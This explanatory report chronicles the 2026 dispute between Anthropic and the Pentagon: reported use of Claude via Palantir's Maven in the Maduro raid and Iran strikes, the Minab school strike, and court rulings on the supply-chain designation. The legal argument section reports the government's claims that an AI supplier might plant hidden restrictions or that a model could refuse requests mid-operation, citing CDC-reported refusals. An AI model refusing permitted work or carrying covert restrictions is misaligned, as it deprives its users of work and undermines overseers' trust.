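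Worker groups asked the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, Bloomberg Government reported.

Tillipman attributed OpenAI's March amendment, which improved the wording on surveillance, to the public backlash. That backlash included the joint letter and a user boycott that helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. But the company kept the "all lawful uses" clause, so its employees did not get the joint refusal they had asked for.

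Google's employees achieved less. In April more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They warned that AI systems make mistakes and "can centralize power", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also argued that Google cannot monitor how its models are used on networks cut off from the internet, and that trust would therefore be the only safeguard.

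News that the deal had been signed came within hours of the letter's publication. Google then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful". One of Turner's colleagues told Nolan anonymously that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May, and that many employees still did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it.

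A similar protest in 2018 had helped end Google's part in Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened the staff's position, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where employees once organised. Google's management could also point out that its main competitors had signed similar terms, and that the one company to refuse them was fighting a supply-chain risk designation in court.

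## January to June 2026: the reported use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The US military was already using Claude in operations that killed people while Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over its future uses. The first of these operations to become public was the raid of 3 January 2026, in which US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela each reported dozens of deaths among their soldiers and security personnel.

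Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid, not just to prepare for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what the model had done, but noted that the military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, wrote that Claude had appeared, through Palantir's software, on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. But he thought it had "played no meaningful role" because the technology was not yet good enough. From conversations at Palantir, he estimated that the language model usually makes up 10 to 20 per cent of a customised application, and often just makes the program easier to use.

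### The question to Palantir

Albergotti reported that, soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarises The Wall Street Journal's version, in which an Anthropic employee asked how the military had used the model. The Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon.

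Officials there interpreted it the same way. One told Axios that Anthropic had seemed to imply it might object, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael later said on a podcast that he had imagined the software going down, or the model refusing a request, during the next such raid. He raised this concern with Hegseth, and it became a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who saw how much they depended on a single supplier, according to Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026).

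Anthropic denied having expressed any concern. Its spokesperson said the company had not talked to the Pentagon about Claude's use in specific operations, or to partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". When Hegseth raised the subject on 24 February, Amodei told him that Anthropic had not gone beyond standard operating conversations with Palantir (Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Neither denial rules out that somebody asked the question, and the two sides mainly disagree about what the question meant.

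The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell why an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. Michael had counted the episode against Anthropic in his memorandum of 2 March, and he later explained that the executive had raised the question with a supplier of the Pentagon's operational software. The court named neither the supplier nor the operation, but the description fits the press accounts of Palantir and the raid. The government's file did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the use immoral or illegal, or had some other worry. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

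Michael's own memorandum weakens his complaint, because he wrote that Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use. Anthropic cannot see what the military does with Claude, so it can find out whether its policy is working only by asking, and Palantir was the obvious company to ask. An officer planning the next raid would still want to know what Anthropic might do if it disliked Palantir's answer. Amodei's assurance should have settled that question, at least for this operation.

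A source told Fox News (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*) that Anthropic had visibility into classified use of Claude and was confident that all of it complied with its usage policy. The court's findings contradict the claim about visibility. If Anthropic was confident, it was probably relying on what its partners and the Pentagon had told it.

Albergotti traced the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon to this exchange. It clearly made officials more suspicious, but the dispute over usage restrictions had begun the previous autumn.

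### What the Maven Smart System does

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, eight weeks after the raid and a day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out had barely begun, and Claude was still part of the military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for it in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around possible targets, and a person checks the label. If the user selects the target, Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares them by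 distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

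Most of Maven's functions do not require a language model. Maven used Claude through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and CSIS found that Anthropic's models had powered all of Maven's language features up to the time it wrote. These features let users ask questions in plain English, analyse uploaded documents and request possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models could also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. An anonymous official at the agency estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven later in 2026.

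### Claude in the strikes on Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. During the planning, Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, The Washington Post reported. The Guardian added that Palantir's system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike (The Decoder summarised both reports). The Wall Street Journal described Central Command as using Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", in words that Olson (2026) quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

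These reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, and the first two mostly describe Maven as a whole. They do not establish which steps Claude performed. For example, Palantir's own software may have matched the weapons to the targets. The New York Times' sources, as quoted by Futurism, described a more modest role for Claude, which was to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. A point of interest is something an officer should look at, and turning it into an approved target should take several more steps.

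Some later coverage confused the targets suggested with the targets hit. The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, apparently combining the joint system's hundreds of suggestions with the 1,000 targets that US forces hit.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle's *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The number of targets had reached 13,000 by 6 April (Manson and Chang, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that the White House called them all legitimate military targets, but that news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

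### The strike on the school in Minab

The buildings hit on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that its site had once been part of their base. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds.

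Sources disagree on how many people died:

- Amnesty International reported more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026).
- Bloomberg's investigation also put the total above 150, with at least 123 children.
- Michigan Public (2026), an American public radio station, gave a figure of at least 165 civilians.
- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175, most of them young children (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*).

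The highest of these figures comes from a government at war with the United States, but the others are not far below it.

Trump at one point blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and suggested that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Israel said it had no role in the strike, and two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not discussed this target with Israeli forces beforehand.

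Later reports explained how the old data might have survived:

- **A lost note.** An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because their systems were not connected. The Los Angeles Times reported this, according to The Decoder.
- **Ignored warnings.** The Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored it for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN. They said this had directly contributed to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).
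- **Cuts and overreliance on AI.** In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identified the AI system as Maven.

These accounts are reasonably consistent, but AI's role is disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry might find. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

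Palantir and the investigators could both be right. If the database listed the building as a naval facility, Maven may have displayed that entry accurately. The mistake would then be both human error and overreliance on AI, because people trusted the display and skipped the hours of checking that analysts used to do.

Nobody has shown publicly that Claude had any part in choosing the school. Bloomberg's findings, as summarised, concern Maven, which contains a lot of AI besides Claude. An officer might have taken the coordinates from an old target list without using a language model. Claude might equally have ranked the building or summarised its file. The Pentagon's records could presumably settle this, but it has not released them.

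The formal investigation began in March, with plans to interview everyone from planners to the crews who carried out the strike. In July the Associated Press (2026) quoted an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, but the administration had still not directly accepted blame or released any findings. CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 13 July lawmakers demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

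Bloomberg reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

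### Amodei's claim that no limit was crossed

In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the Minab strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He said Anthropic's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had obeyed it. He added that the interviewer was describing a "use case that doesn't even violate our red lines" (Paul, 2026, *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*).

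Amodei also defended the wider use of Claude in the war. He argued that a more effective American military deters wars, and that a supplier has to leave policy "in the hands of the military decision makers".

He is probably right about the wording of the two limits. The ban on mass surveillance covers Americans, so it does not apply to a strike in Iran. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers weapons that select their own targets, so it does not apply to a Tomahawk sent to coordinates that officers drew up, or to software that only proposes targets to a person. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* accused the military of using Claude to attack Iran with "lethal autonomous weapons", but what is publicly known about Maven and the Minab strike does not fit that description.

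The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used the model. That is a fair point about what he knew, but he did say "I think", and he had some grounds for it. Cooper had stated publicly that humans approved the strikes, and the preliminary inquiry described officers creating the coordinates, though neither proves that anyone examined this target properly.

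The limit does not require careful review, since an officer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds has still decided on the attack. The wording in Anthropic's complaint, "without human oversight", is even looser, because a person can oversee a system without approving each strike.

A use of Claude can also stay within the two red lines but violate other parts of Anthropic's usage policy. Manson and Chang reported Amodei as saying that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, a broader claim than the one about red lines. The California court's summary of what the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted does not mention targeting. Anthropic's 2023 ban on battlefield management would almost certainly have prohibited ranking targets for an air campaign. So Amodei's answer is accurate partly because Anthropic had already dropped the rules that a targeting system would have broken.

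His answer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for the limit, which was that Claude is unreliable. If officers accept most of the system's suggestions without checking them, Claude's mistakes will go uncorrected almost as often as they would with no officer involved.

### What human approval is worth

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval amounts to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, supports military AI but has a similar worry. He said at a Stanford workshop in June that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human judgement. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. He feared that officers with "Type A" personalities would use any time AI saved to make more decisions, rather than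 to think longer about each one.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each because planners had prepared many of the targets in advance and many people worked in parallel. If a cell of 20 people, with half on duty at any time, had to review all 1,000 targets in one day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time for everything from reading the intelligence to choosing the weapon. With 2,000 people on the same shifts, each target would get 24 person-hours. Central Command has not said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets or how long they took.

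The reviewers' task also depends on how often the system is wrong. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are for image recognition, not Claude, and CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises. Greater accuracy would reduce mistakes, but it could also make reviewers less careful, because someone who has just approved two hundred correct suggestions will probably not check the next one closely.

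Critics of Maven often cite an earlier example from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a militant, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The Minab strike offers more direct evidence about American practice, if CNN's sources are right. They say the software flagged the old intelligence for another check, and people chose not to do it because they were in a hurry. This counts against blaming the software for the strike, but it also weakens the case for Amodei's principle, which relies on people to catch the software's errors.

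Defenders of Maven can reply that people working from paper files would have had the same outdated entry for the school, and perhaps no automatic warning that the entry was old. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true of a single strike, but if AI halves the share of strikes that go wrong and the military carries out ten times as many a day, the military will make five times as many mistakes. Semafor, which did not blame AI for Minab, made much the same point about errors at scale.

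The best way to test whether officers' approval is more than a formality would be to measure how often they reject Maven's proposals and how long they take to do so. The Pentagon has apparently not published either figure.

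## March to August 2026: the California court finds the measures unlawful

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under section 4713, so Anthropic challenged that one there directly. It challenged everything else before Judge Lin in San Francisco, including the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Each court could strike down only the designation before it, so Anthropic needed to win both cases to return to the Pentagon's covered systems.

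### The injunction of 26 March

When it sued on 9 March, Anthropic asked Lin to stop the measures while the case went on. To get this preliminary injunction, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win, that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the order was fair to both sides and served the public interest.

The measures had already done Anthropic considerable harm. Lin's opinion, reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, mentions three deals valued at over $180 million that collapsed just before closing. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that it could lose from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the measures. The government did not dispute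 that Anthropic would be unable to recover this money from it later.

Lin called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The government's main objection to an injunction was that it would expose national security systems to sabotage by a hostile supplier. Lin answered that her order would not require the Pentagon to keep Claude in those systems. She wrote that it "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

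The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred 17 agencies from carrying out Trump's order, and barred Hegseth and the Pentagon from enforcing the section 3252 designation or the ban on contractors. It left them free to do anything they could lawfully have done on 27 February before Trump's post, such as moving to another AI supplier. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100, because the government had not shown that the injunction would cost it anything. Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay from the appeals court, but it never did.

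### The hearing of 30 July

In April Lin refused to pause the California case while the D.C. Circuit considered the other designation, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Both sides then asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts.

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports live on the hearing on 30 July. Lin began by saying that the evidence looked much as it had in March and, if anything, the government's position had got worse. It troubled her that the government could justify punishing a contractor for criticising it by saying that the criticism had destroyed its trust.

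James Harlow, for the government, argued that AI requires an unusual amount of trust. He said the military can take a rifle apart to check that it was built to specification, but cannot inspect a frontier AI model that way. He added that each new version gives the supplier another chance to add a hidden restriction. Lin asked whether drones were really so different, since a manufacturer could hide software in a new shipment that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that AI models are so large and opaque that they differ fundamentally even from ordinary software.

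He accepted that the government needed specific facts to justify its distrust of Anthropic. His list included:

- the company's refusal to permit all lawful uses
- an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation
- its disclosure of the contract dispute to the public
- an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leadership
- the refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met in 2025, as an example of what a hidden restriction might do.

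Harlow said the executive had asked whether it was right to use Claude in the operation, not whether Claude was suitable for the job. He would not give the exact question in public because it concerned active military operations, so Lin could not check Harlow's interpretation.

Michael Mongan, representing Anthropic, replied that every frontier AI company has opaque models and privileged access to them before delivery. He argued that the government therefore needed a further reason to single out Anthropic, and that a contract dispute and public criticism did not make a company an adversary.

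Lin also asked Harlow to suppose that the government cancelled the contracts of every defence contractor who had ever criticised the president, on the grounds that it could no longer trust them. Harlow would not say that this would violate the First Amendment, saying it would depend on the facts the government could present. Lin later cited his reluctance to answer such questions as a sign of the "slippery slope ahead" if the government could punish critics merely by saying it had lost trust in them.

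### What was left of the government's case

Lin issued her 59-page judgment on 27 August. By then the government had given up most of its technical case for the designation. At the March hearing its lawyer admitted he was not aware that the Pentagon knew of any way for Anthropic to change its products without the department's consent. In its later briefs the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model, and Lin treated this as a concession that the risk was unfounded.

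The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic with future models.

### Retaliation for speech

To prove a First Amendment violation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

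The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people. For evidence of motive, Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael had treated the company's conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it in his memorandum. Trump and Hegseth had also acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

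Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure because the private talks had been so polite. That reading is debatable, since Trump went on in the same sentence to accuse the company of forcing the Pentagon to obey its terms of service. The other passages are much clearer.

The government argued that refusing a contract term is conduct, not speech. In March Lin had protected Anthropic's public statements about the talks but left open whether private negotiations alone could count as speech. In August she held that what Anthropic told the Pentagon in private to explain its limits was also protected speech. She relied partly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state over pay and benefits as a matter of great public concern. On this reasoning, the Pentagon may not punish a supplier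 for explaining its terms, though it can still turn down the supplier if it dislikes them.

The government also said it would have seen the same risk and made the same decision if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The dates give this some support. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, and he would have dropped the threat if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses".

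Lin replied that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the government praised the company and gave it a security clearance. She found no mention of Anthropic being untrustworthy until the dispute had reached the press, which happened before Hegseth made his threat.

Lin also cited the government's own filings in ruling against it. In March the government had argued that the measures would not have happened if Anthropic had accepted its terms. By the summer it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which Lin took to mean that the company would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the terms. The government had the burden of proof and could hardly meet it with two incompatible explanations. Even so, Hegseth might well have carried out his threat against a company that refused quietly, and an appeals court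 could give that possibility more weight than Lin did.

The government wanted Lin to apply a more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Under *Pickering*, the government may restrict its employees' speech more than other citizens' speech if its interest in running its operations outweighs their right to speak. The Supreme Court extended this test to independent contractors in 1996. The government argued that it had a compelling interest in protecting military systems from a company it no longer trusted.

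Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go far beyond managing a contract. Harlow had conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover such measures.

She thought the government would lose under *Pickering* anyway. The danger of Anthropic poisoning a model was hypothetical and could not justify banning Claude at agencies with no national security role. The government had also behaved as if it did not believe in the danger, by threatening to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, continuing to negotiate after the designation and later discussing work with the company on its new Mythos model.

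Courts usually defer to the government on national security, partly because officials know more about the threats. Lin accepted this but quoted the Supreme Court's ruling in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

Lin also had to address a 2026 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. A federal employees' union had challenged an executive order as retaliation. The Ninth Circuit found that hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were not enough to prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin distinguished the two cases because in Anthropic's the hostile language was in the challenged measures themselves. That is true of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and, in milder form, of Michael's memorandum.

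### No chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to give people a fair process before it deprives them of liberty or property. Damage to a person's reputation can trigger this protection if it comes with the loss of a legal right, but not on its own. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied the rule to a law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them alcohol.

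Nine days before Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit did the same for Hesai, which the government had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". The listing made Hesai ineligible for certain government contracts. Lin found that Anthropic was in a similar position because the government had officially labelled it a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma and pointed to reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was protecting the company at the time.

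She then weighed Anthropic's interest against the government's and considered how likely a mistake was without a hearing. She thought the risk was high because Michael had been wrong about access to deployed models.

The government can sometimes act first and hear objections later. If it warned a suspected terrorist group of an asset freeze, for example, the group might move the money. Lin found no comparable urgency here, because the Pentagon decides when to install any future Claude model.

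The government also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards, and that section 3252 allows the government to withhold information about a designation. Lin answered that later remedies were not enough without a strong reason to skip the hearing. Secrecy was not such a reason, because the government had filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

### Covert sabotage and open disagreement

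Anthropic also challenged the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Lin agreed that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in negotiations and in public.

The government said that the company's hostility and its questions about Claude's use raised the risk of sabotage. It added that the Pentagon specialises in such predictions, so the court should give them the greatest deference. Lin wrote that the designation was unlawful even under "maximum deference", because the Pentagon had given no concrete reason to expect a secret attack. If the Pentagon could designate any supplier it found arrogant or hard to trust, Congress's requirement that the exclusion be necessary would have no effect.

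The August ruling does not exempt American companies from section 3252. In March Lin had assumed, without deciding, that a domestic company can be an "adversary", and in August she based her reasoning on Anthropic's conduct, not its nationality. The Pentagon could presumably still designate an American supplier if it had evidence that the supplier planned to tamper with its software.

Lin also thought the Pentagon could have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help. The government objected that these powers would not deal properly with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred.

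Her example of such a rule is not entirely convincing. The rule applies to suppliers that the government has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar, or that have been voluntarily excluded, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. But the statute required the Pentagon to explain why this or any other milder measure would fail, and the Pentagon had not done so.

The government admitted procedural errors but called them harmless. A court can accept that only if the errors clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. Lin was not persuaded, even though the government had written that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action", which might suggest that a proper risk assessment would have changed nothing. Lin reasoned that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done if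 he had properly briefed it.

Hegseth's ban on contractors was an easier case because the government no longer claimed that any statute authorised it. It argued instead that the post had no legal effect, so the court had nothing to review. Lin held that Hegseth had announced a final decision in unqualified terms and that companies had good reason to obey it. She reasoned that if an order escaped review because the official had no power to issue it, courts could never review the most clearly unlawful orders.

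### An arbitrary decision

A court can also set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave an implausible explanation. In a 2019 case about the census, the Supreme Court added that an agency may not hide its real reason behind a contrived one. Lin thought the government had probably hidden its real reason for the measures against Anthropic in this way.

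The government argued that officials may favour a result before they begin the formal process. It relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an agency had genuinely reconsidered an immigration policy despite its known preference. That agency had taken six weeks, whereas Hegseth signed the designation two working days after announcing it. The speed looked worse because the file showed no earlier supply-chain concern and the government's account of the danger had changed.

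Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at the agency's file, but Lin also admitted Michael's "very close" email because the file already suggested bad faith. She wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without the email.

### The claim Anthropic lost

Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump exceeded his powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. Under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a president who goes beyond a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes only in passing, and it had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority of his own to give the order.

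The loss made little practical difference, because Lin had already found that the order was unlawful retaliation. Trump was not a defendant, but she could stop agencies from carrying out the order. She did not decide whether a president may order the whole government to drop a supplier for a reason other than its speech.

Anthropic won only part of its claim that the agencies themselves had imposed unauthorised sanctions. Lin found against nine of them, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, and rejected the government's description of their actions as "internal IT housekeeping". Five others had taken steps to obey Trump, but the record did not show that they had reached a final decision. These were the departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lin dismissed all claims against four more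 bodies, including the Social Security Administration, because Anthropic had no evidence that they had taken part.

### The remedy and the government's appeals

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon but leave it in force in the meantime. At the hearing Harlow had said the Pentagon would probably correct any procedural mistakes and reach the same decision. The D.C. Circuit had done this with Hesai's listing, but it had found only procedural errors in that case. Lin found that Anthropic's designation also violated the statute's substantive requirements, and that the government had shown no harm from five months under her preliminary injunction. She held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. The injunction was to follow in a separate order, and she refused to delay it for a week.

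Anthropic did not regain its position as a military supplier. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Harlow had told her in July that the department was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and would finish by 30 September. Lin expressed no view on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. She had written in March that the court could not answer that question.

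The government had appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported. It later asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, whose decision might narrow the issues or make the appeal unnecessary. The Ninth Circuit agreed in April, according to MLex (2026).

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, so the case may not be over (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Ninth Circuit appeal has become less important, because a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one. The government would need a separate appeal to overturn the August judgment, and it is unclear whether it has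 filed one.

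## April to December 2026: the D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation

The California judgment did not affect the designation under section 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. On 11 March, Anthropic asked that court for an emergency stay, which would have suspended the designation until the judges ruled on it.

### The refusal of a stay

Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the stay on 8 April, 13 days after Lin granted an injunction in California. According to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026), they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained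 "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran.

Lin had seen little danger in an injunction because the Pentagon could still stop using Claude. A stay in Washington would also have left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, but it would have suspended the power Hegseth was using to keep Claude out of contractors' products.

The order also gave an early sign of how the free speech claim would go. The judges called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to an extract in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

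The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and asked both sides, among other questions, whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them to the Pentagon. The law firm Jones Walker noted Lin's earlier finding that Anthropic could not affect a model after deployment. If the D.C. Circuit read the record the same way, the firm thought, the technical case for this designation would fail too. This proved too optimistic, because the majority cared more about what Anthropic could do before delivery.

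### The argument in May and the reconsideration in June

According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Anthropic had 15 supporting briefs from outside parties, including 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The government had one, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Trump appointees Katsas and Rao, sounded unpersuaded by Anthropic. Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

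Courthouse News reported that Katsas had no doubt that Anthropic was a "good corporate citizen". But he was troubled that a supplier was deciding what a commercial product could do, and he mentioned Anthropic's restrictions on election denial and misinformation. He also asked why the company could not build its ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, replied that this was not currently possible. Dunbar also argued that if Hegseth doubted his own department's testing, he could address that in his decisions about buying new models, without "a never-before-used blacklisting authority".

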